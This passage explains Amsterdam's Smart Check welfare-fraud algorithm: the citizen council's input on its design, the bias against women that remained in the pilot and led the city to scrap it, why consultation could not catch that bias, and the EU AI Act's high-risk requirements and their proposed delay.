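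Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check shows what consultation can and cannot achieve. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check as a tool to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a citizen council on work, participation and income gave valuable input on its design and use. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) presents Smart Check as an attempt to break with a decade of discriminatory algorithms.

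Early tests revealed bias and the city revised the algorithm, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. In a pilot with real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

Consulting citizens did not prevent this bias, and the city stopped because of the pilot's results, not an objection from the council. Citizens can say whether a city should use software to look for fraud at all, but they need data on actual decisions to tell how often a model will wrongly flag women. AI FORA's workshops did not include such a pilot, so they could not have found this kind of error in the systems they discussed.

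The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight for these systems, but does not require asking applicants what the criteria should be. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these requirements, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
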